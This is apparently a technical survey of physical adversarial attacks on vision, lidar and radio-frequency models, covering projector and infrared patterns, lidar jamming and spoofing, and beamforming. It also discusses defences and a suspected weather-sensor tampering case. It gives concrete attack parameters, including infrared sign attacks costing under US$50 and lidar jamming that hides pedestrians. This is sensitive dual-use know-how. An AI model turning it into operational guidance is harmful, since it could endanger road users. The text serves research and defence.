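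Harraq found that the classifiers relied mainly on rapid frame-to-frame flicker. Adding flicker at 12 to 12.5 cycles per second to the signals extracted from real videos made 99.8% of them appear fake. A lamp might produce similar flicker and so discredit a genuine video, but Harraq did not test this. Harraq recommends that developers run their detectors on the background, shuffle the order of the frames, and test rhythms inside and outside the heart-rate range separately. These checks would show whether a detector responds to a pulse, but not whether the pulse came from a heart or a lamp.

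## Projected and infrared light against cameras

A lamp can fake a pulse just by changing the brightness of a whole face over time. To make a model misclassify one object as another, an attacker usually needs a pattern, with more light in some places than in others. Projecting such a pattern onto a real object is harder than computing one for a digital image, because the projector, the object, the room and the camera each change the pattern before it reaches the model.

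### From projector level to camera reading

Suppose an attacker wants part of an object to look 40 units brighter on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, and raises that part of the projected image by 40 levels. The camera will rarely record a rise of 40. A projector's light output often grows roughly with the power 2.2 of the level, so a step near the top of the range adds more light than the same step near the bottom. The surface then absorbs part of the light, and the room adds light of its own. For a single colour, a simple model is

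reading = b + v · (level/255)^2.2

where b is the reading from room light alone and v is what the projector adds at full power. In the invented example below, a light grey surface in a dim room has b = 60 and v = 150. A black surface has a tenth of each. In a bright room, b rises to 230 for the grey surface.

| Surface and room | Level 100 | Level 140 | Level 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grey, dim room | 79 | 100 | 130 |
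| Black, dim room | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Light grey, bright room | 249 | 255 | 255 |
| Light grey, bright room, shorter exposure | 92 | 100 | 111 |

On the grey surface in the dim room, an increase of 40 levels adds 30 units, while a decrease of 40 removes only 21. The black surface hardly changes. In the bright room the grey surface saturates, so extra light has no effect. A shorter exposure can prevent saturation, but it also shrinks the attacker's changes.

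Colour adds a further difficulty. A red shirt reflects little blue light, so the attacker can hardly raise its blue reading.

### A projector model inside the optimisation

In 2021, Gnanasambandam and colleagues built these effects into the attack's optimisation. They called the method OPAD, for optical adversarial attack. For each pixel, their model of the camera's reading is

x = V · M(f) + b

Here f contains the red, green and blue levels sent to the projector, M is the projector's nonlinear response, V is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the surface turns projector colours into camera colours, and b is the room light. If the attacker starts from a uniform pattern f₀ and changes it by u, the perturbation in the camera's picture is

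δ = V · [M(f₀ + u) − M(f₀)]

Room light cancels out of this formula, so it weakens the attack only through saturation, exposure and noise. The attacker looks for the u that makes the classifier most confident in the target class, subject to

‖δ‖ < α and 0 ≤ f₀ + u ≤ 1

The first condition keeps the picture close to the uniformly lit scene, and the second keeps the pattern within the projector's range. Without the second, the optimiser gave a cardigan colours that the projector could not produce.

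The attacker estimates V, M and b from six calibration pictures of the scene. The attack then needs only one projection, whereas several earlier light attacks had to project, photograph and adjust repeatedly.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried 64 targeted OPAD attacks on four real objects, and 31 succeeded. In a separate test with a book and 15 target classes, OPAD succeeded ten times and an earlier method, which applied one colour correction to the whole scene, three times. Outdoors, OPAD made a classifier misclassify a metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign. An attack on the stop sign still worked after the camera had moved by 30 degrees, but failed when the camera zoomed out too far or when its sensitivity was so high that many pixels saturated.

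### Which objects resist the projector

The OPAD paper analyses the attack's limits for a linear classifier. For each pixel, the colours that the projector can produce form a three-dimensional shape. The shape is large if the surface responds well to all three projector colours. If different mixtures of projector light give almost the same camera colour, the shape is almost flat, and the attacker can change the pixel's colour in only a few directions. The attack can succeed only if some reachable combination of colours lies across the classifier's decision boundary. Shiny objects and those with saturated colours are therefore difficult targets, while cloth and rough surfaces are easier.

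The paper describes this as a theoretical guarantee that tells an attacker exactly which objects are vulnerable. For neural networks, whose boundaries are curved and unknown, it is better to treat it as an explanation. The experiments support it only partly:

| Object | Target: poncho | Wool | Buckler (a shield) | Jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Basketball | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
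| Mug | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Teddy bear | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The cardigan was vulnerable whatever the target class, as the optical explanation predicts. The attack could usually get the mug classified as a jug and the teddy bear as wool, but attacks on these two objects with other targets nearly all failed. The mug's optics were the same each time, so resemblance between the object and the target class must matter too.

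Gnanasambandam and colleagues also concluded that they could not make the attack unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive the losses on the way to the camera. They suggested, without testing either idea, that defenders could light important objects so that key features are almost saturated, or project their own patterns onto the objects.

### Learning the projection from examples

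In *SPAA*, a year before OPAD, Huang and Ling (2020) trained a neural network to predict what the camera would see. For each scene they projected 500 sample images and photographed the results, which took three minutes. One part of the network learned how the projected image lines up with the camera's view, and another learned how its colours change. The network also received a mask of the areas the projector's light could not reach.

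With this network in place of the real projector and camera, the attacker can calculate gradients back to the projected pattern. SPAA takes steps towards the target class until the classifier's confidence reaches 90% and the change is larger than a chosen minimum. It then takes steps that make the change smaller, and switches back whenever either condition fails.

Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a two-step method that computes an ordinary digital attack and then searches for a projection to reproduce it. Across 13 scenes and three classifiers, SPAA's targeted attacks succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the two-step method with perturbations of similar size. The digital attack sometimes relied on changes inside a shadow, where the projector could not add light. Raising SPAA's minimum perturbation increased its success rate from 61% at the lowest setting to 90% at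 the highest, but made the pattern more visible.

OPAD needs far fewer pictures than SPAA and its model has interpretable parts, but SPAA deals better with shadows and uneven shapes. Their success rates do not show which is stronger, because the tests used different objects, targets and classifiers. Both depend on a calibrated scene, and Huang and Ling name sensitivity to room light as a limitation. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patterns earlier researchers had designed with computer graphics did worse in reality, because reflectance, room light and camera noise are hard to simulate.

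Later methods were designed to make the patterns less specific. *CAPAA* (2025) optimises one pattern against several classifiers, and *VIPA* also optimises it for 18 camera positions. In tests from 20 new positions per scene, SPAA caused a misclassification 58% of the time and produced the target class 7% of the time, compared with 75% and 32% for *VIPA*. These tests used smaller perturbations than SPAA's original tests, so the new positions may not account for all of the drop in SPAA's success rate. *VIPA* still works poorly on dark surfaces, and even a slight movement of the object can misalign the pattern.

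### Dimming light that the attacker supplied

OPAD and SPAA both use uniform grey light as the offset in the half-radius-plus-offset identity, so they can dim it locally as well as brighten it. In OPAD's formula, u can range from −f₀ to 1 − f₀, so its changes relative to the lit scene can be negative or positive. Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the grey light as an unavoidable effect of switching on a projector, while Huang and Ling chose it to reduce camera noise in dark scenes. Neither team's main experiments compared a grey starting pattern with a black one, so they don't show how much the attacks gain from dimming.

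OPAD's grey, at level 140, leaves slightly more room to dim than to brighten when measured in projector levels, but much more room to brighten when measured in actual light. With light output proportional to the level raised to the power 2.2, level 140 produces about 27% of the projector's full output, so the attacker can remove up to about 27% of that full output or add up to about 73%.

Ambient light limits how much a projector can darken a spot by switching off its own light there. Suppose a 3,600-lumen projector, the brightness used for OPAD, covers two square metres evenly. It delivers 1,800 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) at full power and about 480 lux at level 140. In a room with 100 lux of ambient light, switching off one spot from level 140 reduces the total there from 580 to 100 lux, or by 83%. On a cloudy day with 10,000 lux, it reduces the total from 10,480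 to 10,000 lux, or by less than 5%.

### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Near-infrared light is invisible to people, but many camera sensors detect it unless a filter blocks it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (September 2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used it to make sign-recognition models misread traffic signs. They shone an infrared lamp at the signs through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the light, so the parts of the sign behind them look normal to the camera while the rest takes on a reddish tint. The attack only adds light to the unlit sign, but the squares make parts of it darker than they would be under the full lamp, much as a projector can darken an area by dimming the grey it already projects there.

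This is a black-box attack, in which the attacker can submit images to the classifier and see the probability it assigns to each sign. Zimmer and colleagues assume the car relies on cameras alone, without an infrared filter. They say carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money and weakens night vision. They studied five goals: making a speed limit look like the lowest one, making it look like the highest one, turning a stop sign into a speed limit, causing any misreading, and hiding the sign completely.

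To simulate the lamp, they first photographed signs with and without it. The lamp's effect on each colour channel c is

new reading = old reading + ρ_c · (old red reading)

where ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as the surrounding light grows. If a white area has a red reading of 120 and ρ is 0.5, the lamp raises it to 180. If daylight reduces ρ to 0.1, the reading rises only to 132, and the pattern is much fainter. Black numerals hardly change in either case.

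The attacker finds a pattern with a gradient-free search. It starts with randomly placed squares, replaces half of them at random, and keeps the new arrangement only if it brings the classifier closer to the attacker's goal. Later steps replace fewer and fewer squares. For physical attacks, the search also averages over different viewing angles, distances, brightness levels and small misalignments, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view.

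### Effort and ambient light

In simulation on German signs at 10 lux, the attack needed an average of 28 queries to get a speed limit sign misread as the highest limit, 128 to get it misread as the lowest, and 376 to get a stop sign misread as a speed limit. The more robust physical patterns had a limit of 2,500 queries and took about four minutes each to compute. The equipment cost less than US$50 and took less than a minute to set up.

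Simulated success fell sharply once the light on the sign exceeded about 3,000 lux:

| Light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 57.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 15.1% |

The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux and never above 1,100. A weaker lamp had worked only up to 300 lux. Daylight is often above 10,000 lux, so the physical results apply to dusk, very dark weather and places such as indoor car parks, and do not show that the attack works on an ordinary sunny road.

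The attack was reliable within that range. Indoors, all ten patterns for each goal succeeded. Outdoors, nine of ten succeeded for the lowest speed limit, eight for the highest, and all ten for the other goals. With the lamp two metres from the sign, the success rate averaged over 90% at almost all camera positions between four and nine metres away. In videos from a car moving at 30 km/h, the models misread or missed the sign in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on the goal. Nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera. An infrared spot without a pattern did not change the classification, so the pattern, rather than the extra light alone, caused the errors.

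Zimmer and colleagues tested sign-recognition models rather than complete cars. A car that checks signs against a map or tracks them over time might react differently, although the team argues that such consistent errors would get past a check for sudden changes.

### Filters and shape counting

The simplest defence is an infrared filter. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested one against a rotating infrared display mounted in front of a sign, using the same type of sensor as Zimmer and colleagues' main camera. Two classifiers misread every image without the filter and read every image correctly with it. Zimmer and colleagues agree that a filter hides the pattern but consider it impractical as a general solution. However, the loss of night vision caused by the filter hardly matters for a camera that works only in good light.

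One proposed software defence, for cameras without a filter, counts the distinct shapes in an image and rejects the image if there are too many, because the attack patterns break a sign up into many small areas. With a threshold of 22 shapes, it missed 2% of attacks in images from a stationary camera and rejected no normal signs. With a threshold of nine, it missed 25% of attacks in images from a moving car. Signs in these images were often small and far away, which makes shapes harder to separate.

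The defence did much better than smoothing the image or training on attacked examples, which both left simulated attacks succeeding more than 60% of the time. But Zimmer and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same images they report results on, which may make the defence look better than it is. They also did not test an attacker who deliberately uses fewer shapes. Such an attacker might still do well, because in their simulation at 2,000 lux, reducing the maximum number of squares from 192 to 32 lowered the success rate for the lowest speed limit only from 92.5% to 76.8%.

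Kühr and colleagues' detector instead checks images for the magenta tint that their sensor records around bright infrared light. It detected between 55% and 99% of attacks, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. Other sensors may show a different tint, so the detector would need adjusting for each sensor type.

### Brightness, aim and knowledge of the scene

| Attack | Preparation | Movement | Light |
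|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD | Six pictures of the scene | Tolerated a 30-degree camera move in one test | Worked outdoors, at an unreported light level |
| SPAA | 500 pictures of the scene | Weak from new camera positions | Sensitive to room light |
| *VIPA* | Pictures from 18 positions | Handles new camera positions, but the object must stay still | Struggles with dark surfaces |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Queries to a sign classifier | Worked from a moving car | Physical tests up to 1,100 lux |

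The visible-light attacks need detailed knowledge of the scene largely because they are designed to make only small changes, and small errors in the projector model can ruin a faint pattern. People cannot see infrared light, so Zimmer and colleagues could use coarse, strong patterns that work despite errors. They therefore needed no model of the particular street.

Precise aim matters for both attacks. Zimmer and colleagues lined up their lamp with the sign using a live camera image. When Kühr and colleagues placed their display at the best spot on a stop sign, it fooled two models in at least 41% of frames from five and ten metres. It fooled them in at most 5% when they placed it elsewhere. Attackers can improve their aim with practice, and both teams planned their attacks in simulation beforehand.

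Surrounding light is harder to overcome, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* names it as the main practical weakness of optical attacks. If a pattern needs the same contrast in all conditions, an attacker who succeeds at 1,100 lux needs about nine times as much light at 10,000 lux. Daylight causes a different problem for Kühr and colleagues, whose display must complete a full turn during a single camera exposure. Exposures in bright scenes are too short for that, so the team tested the display indoors and at night, where it worked at up to 20 metres.

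*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) extends visible-light attacks to models that process both images and text. An infrared-blocking filter would not help against these attacks, because it lets through the visible light that the camera needs to form an image.

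## Laser and radio attacks in which added energy removes signal

Some attackers can reduce or remove parts of a model's input even though they only emit energy. A laser aimed at a lidar, the laser scanner that many self-driving vehicles use to measure distances, can erase a real pedestrian from the data as well as create objects that don't exist. Radio attackers can likewise weaken a received signal by transmitting another one. A projector, by contrast, can darken a scene only by dimming light that it supplied itself.

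### How a laser pulse becomes a distance

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × waiting time / 2

An echo after 200 nanoseconds means something is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to produce a point cloud, a list of the positions of reflecting surfaces.

While it waits, the receiver records how the strength of the incoming light changes over time, which gives a waveform. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, model the waveform under attack as a sum:

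received waveform = true echoes + attack pulses + noise

The attacker can only add light to the signal a lidar receives, but the lidar then typically keeps the time of the strongest peak and discards the rest. If a true echo of strength 3 arrives after 200 nanoseconds and the attacker adds one pulse of strength 10 at a different time, such a lidar records the time of the attacker's pulse and discards the true echo.

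| Attack pulse arrives after | Reported distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 m | The object appears where it is |
| 400 ns | 60 m | The object appears too far away |
| 100 ns | 15 m | A false point replaces the true one |
| 2 ns | 0.3 m | Software deletes the point as too close |

Adding light to the signal a lidar receives can increase the distance it reports, decrease it, or remove the reading altogether. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated removal. Driving software ignores points below a minimum distance, such as 40 centimetres, so a strong false echo just in front of the sensor removes the real object behind it. Against a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The paper described earlier lidar attacks as "naturally additive", but those attacks also removed true points when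 the sensor reported only one point per direction, because each false point replaced a true one.

### From false points to jamming

By 2017, researchers had created false lidar points at chosen distances. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to aim such points at a neural network that detects obstacles. Their equipment covered only 8 degrees horizontally, and simply injecting a false wall did not fool the network. Optimising the points' positions produced a false obstacle 30% of the time. Also sampling many starting positions, to keep the optimisation from getting stuck, raised this to about 75%.

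*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that succeeded about 80% of the time without knowledge of the model, and a defence that cut the success rate to 5.5%. The defence treats a detected car as suspicious if points are visible behind it, because a solid car would block the laser. Equipment has since improved, and attackers can now alter 99% of the points within an 83-degree sector, according to *SLAMSpoof* (2025).

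Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that they don't interfere with one another. This also stops an attacker from placing false points accurately, because the attacker no longer knows when the sensor will fire. It does not stop jamming, in which the attacker floods the sensor with rapid pulses. The strongest peak in each direction then arrives at a random time, so a real object's points scatter into noise. An attacker who can only add light can therefore hide a real car from such a sensor, even though they can't fake a convincing one.

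Some lidars also use fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the right gap. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, model the chance that a jamming pulse gets through as

min(1, tolerated timing error / interval between attack pulses)

If a sensor tolerated an error of 50 nanoseconds, pulses 1,000 nanoseconds apart would succeed 5% of the time, and pulses 50 nanoseconds apart would succeed every time. Firing that fast overheats and weakens the laser, so the team fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests on two fingerprinting lidars, this removed at least 96% of the points in a sector 20 degrees wide.

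### Tests at high speed and long distance

Before this study, nobody had demonstrated such attacks on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues tested them on a private road, where a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and attacked it to hide the pedestrian. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for ordinary jamming of a Livox Horizon lidar and for the faster pulses against a Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprinting. The columns for misses without an attack are derived from the study's reported detection rates.

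| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong. The attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was within its stopping distance at 60 km/h, which is about 20 metres for braking plus 17 metres for every second of reaction time. The AT128 success rates overstate the attack's effect, because between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack. The effect is clear only beyond 30 metres. The team attributes the drop at shorter range mainly to its receiver, which sometimes failed to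 pick up the lidar's pulses.

They also injected a false wall at 60 km/h, using about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. The attack worked on an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern.

Two further tests used a vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Normally it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under jamming it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. At 15 km/h, a false wall made it stop for as long as the attack lasted. The tests therefore covered high speed and automated driving only separately. The road was also straight and flat, and the attackers knew the lidar's height in advance.

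### A benchmark of injection and removal

Field tests can cover only a few sensors and detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that simulates both kinds of attack on 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. For injection, it copies the laser returns of real vehicles into new scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead, and deletes any real points that the false vehicle would hide. For removal, it deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector aimed at a real vehicle, using rates from the tests on the AT128.

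The table gives results for four of the nine detectors tested, under the strongest injection at a fixed place on the road and under removal in a 60-degree sector. Accuracy is the benchmark's usual score without an attack.

| Detector | Frames used | Accuracy | False vehicles detected | Real vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
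| CenterPoint, multi-frame version | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. The number of frames a detector uses fits the results better than its accuracy does. In these two settings, all four detectors that combine several frames were more vulnerable to injection and less vulnerable to removal than any of the five that use one. DSVT is more accurate than the multi-frame CenterPoint, yet it was less vulnerable to injection.

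The researchers attribute the weakness to training instead. Developers often paste extra cars into training scenes, which may teach a detector to accept cars that appear from nowhere. Their evidence is indirect. They gave a single-frame detector a memory of which places were occupied. The memory helped slightly against removal attacks but made injection attacks more successful in five of six settings. A more direct test would be to train the same detectors with and without pasted cars.

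Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of injection. PTT's score stayed at 74.9 while it accepted half of the false vehicles. The effect of removal depends heavily on whether the last few points survive. At 20 degrees, where the simulation deleted every point, all nine detectors lost at least 94% of the vehicles, including one that also uses camera images. At 60 degrees, where a tenth of the points survived, PTT still found half of the vehicles. On the other fingerprinting lidar in Sato and colleagues' tests, the attack removed only 38% of the points at 60 degrees, so the simulated attacker may be too strong for some sensors. Zhang and colleagues have not yet checked their rankings with real lasers.

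An attacker may be able to hide an object by disturbing only part of it. In a digital study, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) identified the parts of a car that most influence detectors, typically its edges and nearest corner. Attacks on only the most influential viewing angles hid cars using 25% to 50% fewer angles than earlier attacks.

### Moving walls and a vehicle's own position

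Vehicles also use lidar to estimate their position. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and calculates how the vehicle must have moved for the surfaces to line up. A false wall can disrupt this calculation, but a stationary false wall usually has little effect in a street full of real surfaces.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, published in March 2026, made the wall move. If a wall ahead is one metre closer in each new scan, the software may conclude that the vehicle has advanced one metre. The wall must not move too fast, because the software ignores matches between points that are too far apart:

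fastest useful wall speed = largest accepted distance between matched points / time between scans

With a limit of 1 metre and ten scans a second, the position error can grow by up to 10 metres per second. In simulation, it grew by at most 9.8 metres per second, or 4.9 when the limit was half a metre. Flat walls and corners, which push the estimate in a consistent direction, worked with about half the angular width that a curved wall needed.

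The researchers simulated attackers at 100 places along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary one. In an indoor test with a real laser, the success rate was nearly 100% for all three positioning programs. The indoor rates come from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random seeds, not from 100 separate attacks. The lidar was an older model, and the method requires a known scan pattern.

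As a defence, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser cannot affect. When the two disagree, the vehicle navigates by the motion sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the errors caused by attacks. Choosing a good alarm threshold remains difficult when the route is unknown.

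### Recovering the echoes that jamming hides

Jamming destroys the lidar's point cloud, but the true echoes still reach the receiver. In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues showed that a defender can often recover these echoes from the waveform before the lidar discards it.

One way to tell an attacker's pulses from true echoes is to compare receivers, since many modern lidars read several at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pulses in every receiver, while true echoes arrive at different times from different surfaces. Suppose one receiver records peaks at 100, 200 and 300 nanoseconds, and another at 100, 260 and 300. The peaks at 100 and 300 probably come from the attacker, and those at 200 and 260 from real objects.

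One defence subtracts the average waveform, but this leaves remnants of the attack and weakens the true echoes. On simulated data with five receivers, it recovered 38% of the points in one data set, compared with about 3% without any defence. PULSAR-Net, a neural network that marks the attack pulses so that the software can delete them, recovered 86%.

The team then jammed a real lidar that they had built with a manufacturer to output full waveforms. Jamming reduced vehicle detection almost to zero. PULSAR-Net, combined with the best of three detectors, recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h, although it had trained only on simulated attacks. Most existing lidars don't output full waveforms, so the defence would usually require changes to the sensor. It would also fail if the attacker's light saturated the receiver, because the true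 echo would leave no separate peak.

The waveform could also support a simpler safeguard, an alarm for excessive total light. Such an alarm would be monotone, so the attacker could not silence it by adding more light. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles slow down when they detect jamming, which protects the pedestrian but lets the attacker slow traffic at will.

### Why an extra radio wave can lower the power

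Attackers can also disrupt a lidar with radio waves instead of laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio interference at the circuits of five commercial lidars and could add points, remove points or even switch a sensor off. An attacker can remove signal from a radio receiver without interfering with its circuits, because radio waves can cancel each other.

A wave's electric field swings between positive and negative. Two waves of the same frequency add where their peaks coincide and cancel where one's peaks meet the other's troughs. If they would deliver powers P₁ and P₂ separately, together they deliver

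P = P₁ + P₂ + 2√(P₁P₂) · cos φ

where φ is the phase difference, the shift between their cycles. Let P₁ be 100 units.

| Power of the added wave | Peaks coincide (φ = 0°) | φ = 90° | Peaks meet troughs (φ = 180°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 101 | 81 |
| 25 | 225 | 125 | 25 |
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

An added wave with 1% of the original power can therefore lower the total by 19%. But if P₂ is at least four times P₁, the total never falls below P₁.

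Cancelling someone else's signal requires precise timing. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for Wi-Fi and drones, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving a transmitter by about 6 centimetres can turn cancellation into reinforcement. When the phase varies at random, the interference averages to zero and the powers add, which is why a lamp does not cancel daylight.

### Hiding a transmitter's location

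A transmitter with several antennas controls the phases of its own waves. It can make them reinforce each other in one direction and cancel in another, a technique called beamforming. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid, in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization* (2025), simulated an illegal transmitter that uses it to mislead a neural network. The network estimates the transmitter's position from the signal strength at many sensors. In a simplified form of their notation, sensor i measures

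rᵢ = Σᵥ |wᵥ · hᵥᵢ|² · cᵥᵢ + noise

where v numbers the transmitters, wᵥ contains the strength and phase of each antenna, hᵥᵢ describes how the waves line up in the direction of the sensor, and cᵥᵢ is the loss over distance. Waves from one transmitter's antennas combine before squaring, so they can cancel. The powers of separate transmitters add after squaring. In this model, a second transmitter can only raise a sensor's reading, while a single transmitter can lower one by changing its own phases.

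The attacker knows the network's weights and adjusts the antennas by projected gradient ascent under a limit on total power. The transmitter must still reach its own receiver with a clear signal. The attack made the position error up to five times larger with 16 antennas and more than ten times larger with 128. Even with a sensor in every cell of the 100 × 100 metre area, eight antennas could triple the error.

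The researchers simulated one transmitter without reflections from buildings and left out runs in which the optimisation failed to converge. They compared the attack with normal transmission but not with a random beam of equal power, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the optimisation and how much from a beam pattern unlike those in the training data.

### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

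Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, transmitted a real attack signal in December 2025. The detectors turn radio signals into a spectrogram, an image of signal strength by time and frequency, and search it for the patterns of particular drones. The attacker transmits a second signal alongside the drone's, at a tenth of its average power. This second signal, called a universal perturbation, is a short waveform that repeats in a loop and does not need to be synchronised with the drone.

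In digital tests on one type of drone, the optimised waveform reduced the five detectors' detection scores from at least 0.90 to 0.08 or less when the attacker knew the model, and to between 0.33 and 0.64 when the attacker had trained only on other types of model. Random noise of equal power had almost no effect on any of the detectors. In an office test, with transmitters 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiver, the detectors missed between 71.5% and 100% of the target drone's signals under attack, compared with at most 9.6% without the attack. They still found most signals from other drones. The drones in the office test were switched on but not flying, and the attacker had trained on all five types of detector.

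This attack probably works mainly by adding a misleading pattern rather than by cancelling the drone's signal. With a power ratio of one to ten, perfect cancellation would leave 47% of the power. But the two signals are not synchronised, so some parts of the spectrogram become weaker by chance and others stronger, and power rises on average. A digital test that added the two powers without interference would show how much cancellation contributes.

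### When the non-negative model applies

The non-negative model is valid under two conditions. The attacker's signal must add to the existing one without cancelling it, and every later step, up to the model's input, must never turn a rise into a fall. If s is the original physical signal, a is what the attacker adds and g is everything between the sensor and the model, the requirement is

g(s + a) ≥ g(s) for every addition a the attacker can make

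where the comparison applies to each entry of the input separately.

| Model input | Adds without cancelling | Later steps preserve a rise | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped phone count | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| Lidar waveform | Yes | Yes | Valid, apart from noise |
| Lidar point cloud | Yes | No, the strongest peak replaces the others | Not valid |
| Camera image with automatic exposure | Yes | No, the camera may darken the rest | Not valid |
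| Radio power from unsynchronised transmitters | On average | Yes | Valid on average |
| Radio power from one antenna array | No | Yes | Not valid |

An engineer can test whether an emitter only adds signal by recording the model's input with the emitter off and on in the same scene. A fall larger than the normal noise shows that the emitter can also remove signal. Finding no fall is weaker evidence, because another phase, pulse timing or brightness might still cause one. The recording has to come from the model's input, since a light meter beside a jammed lidar would show only an increase. If the input falls, a monotone model no longer guarantees that the attacker can't suppress the alarm, and the analyst should let the simulated attacker remove signal as well as add it.

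## Incidents outside the laboratory

In April 2026, a thermometer at a Paris airport recorded two sudden jumps that decided bets on the city's temperature. In 2020, an artist made Google Maps show traffic jams on empty streets in Berlin. Both incidents show how much can depend on the rule that turns sensor readings into a result. The artist explained his method, but investigators have not established what happened in Paris.

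### Two jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport

France's national weather service, Météo-France, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this station's readings to settle bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Traders could bet for or against each whole degree.

The station's readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump produced the day's highest reading. On 15 April, the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Warming air by 5 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the drop is consistent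 with a heat source near the station, but a gust of warm, dry air could also cause it.

Traders bet about $1.4 million on 6 and 15 April combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on 15 April that the day's high would not be 18 °C, and made a profit of $21,398. If the trader held the bet until it paid out, its price implied a chance of about 1 in 180, so other traders must have considered the day's high almost settled. For 6 April, DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than 30 days old that won nearly $14,000 by staking $735 on a high of 21 °C, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim give the winning temperature as 22 °C in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors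 after Polymarket bets*.

### Statement, inference and rumour

Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It based the complaint on "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data. Technicians had inspected the station, according to a spokesperson, who declined to answer further questions. The agency has not published the evidence.

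Outside analysts inferred tampering mainly because the jumps were isolated. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that no neighbouring station recorded the rise. The analytics firm Bubblemaps reached the same conclusion about the jump on 15 April. A gust of warm air is therefore an unlikely explanation. A faulty sensor could also produce an isolated jump, but it is unlikely that two such faults would happen by chance on evenings with unusual winning bets.

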